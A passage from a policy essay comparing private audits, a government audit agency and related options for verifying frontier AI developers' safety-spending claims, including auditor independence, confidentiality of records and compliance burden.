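Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give the most detailed plan for private audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define such an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They also want auditors to compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They are mainly interested in whether AI systems are dangerous, but a claim about safety spending fits their definition, and they include compute allocation and staff interviews in the access auditors should have.

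One proposal grades AI audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor gets more internal information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the whole organization. The proposal recommends that audits of the most advanced developers reach this level soon. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

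To check the 6% figure, a first-level auditor might add up the chip-hours Anthropic had labeled as safety and confirm the total. A second-level auditor could sample the computing jobs, read the code and project plans, and ask the engineers what each job was for. Only the second audit would be likely to find the mislabeled $50 million training run. That audit resembles DCAA's practice of tracing a charge from the ledger to the time card and then to the person.

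Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and work on standard terms so that a developer could not shop for a lenient firm. They also urge research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit public companies.

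The Pentagon's experience with private firms supports that last idea, provided the overseer examines the evidence behind an audit rather than relying on a checklist as DCAA did.

The plan calls for some caution because it was written partly by people from METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI companies and could gain work from it. It is also weaker on how to compel audits than on how to conduct them. Brundage and colleagues look to insurers and to conditions in government purchases to persuade developers to accept audits. The United States Steel dispute shows that the government may need a product more than the company needs the sale, which makes purchase conditions less reliable. A law requiring audits of every developer above a certain size would avoid this problem.

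#### A government agency

A government agency could have the strongest access to developers' books, because courts would enforce its demands. The agency could also apply the same definitions to every company. But the record of the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) in the 2000s shows that independence and legal rights are not enough to make audits reliable if managers reward auditors for speed.

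A government may also have less reason to want strict audits of AI developers than of defense contractors. DCAA's parent department wants to pay contractors less, but a government that uses AI in its armed forces and wants its AI companies to lead the world may not want to embarrass them. A government hostile to a particular company could use audits to punish it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility to keep standards high. An audit agency also seems a large institution to build mainly to verify one percentage a year for nine companies, and would make more sense if it checked other safety claims as well.

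For verifying spending alone, the private audit looks like the best of the three options, if a public body chooses the auditor and a law guarantees access. Without that guarantee, the developer can still stop an audit halfway, and the rules on auditor independence matter much less.

### Secrecy and burden

Developers' strongest objection is that their records are very valuable to competitors. In November, the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, writing that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,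 defended the redactions on the same grounds.

The objection is stronger than the one Newport News made about its tax returns. A shipyard loses business if its cost data leak, but a leaked method for training AI faster may speed up every developer, including careless ones, and people outside the industry bear part of the risk.

But that objection applies to publishing the records, and an auditor can read them privately. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, made this point the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress should also want the full report and should subpoena it. A company has some reason to doubt that a copy sent to a committee would stay there, since politicians may be bad at keeping technical secrets. The risk of a leak is smaller with a few auditors who work at the company's offices. Brundage and colleagues suggest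 showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, and security testers.

An auditor of safety spending would also need to publish less than METR did. METR had to explain how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, and most of the reasons were secret. The auditor could publish the share of spending that went to safety, the method used to calculate it, and an opinion on whether the records supported the figure. A rival would learn little from that share about how to train a better model. It might learn more from an exact split of compute between different kinds of training, but the auditor could keep that confidential.

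The burden of an audit is easier to limit. California's strictest duties already apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and an audit law could use a similar cutoff. Large developers also have some of the records an audit would need, since Anthropic must have tracked its compute to estimate its 6%. Dividing salaries and shared costs would take more work, and an engineer who switches between a safety project and a product several times a day might have to start keeping a time card. The company could reasonably ask to estimate such time from a sample of weeks.

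A developer may predict much greater disruption than this. United States Steel did too, but less than three weeks after the Board refused to grant it a waiver, the company decided that its existing accounting system was sufficient.
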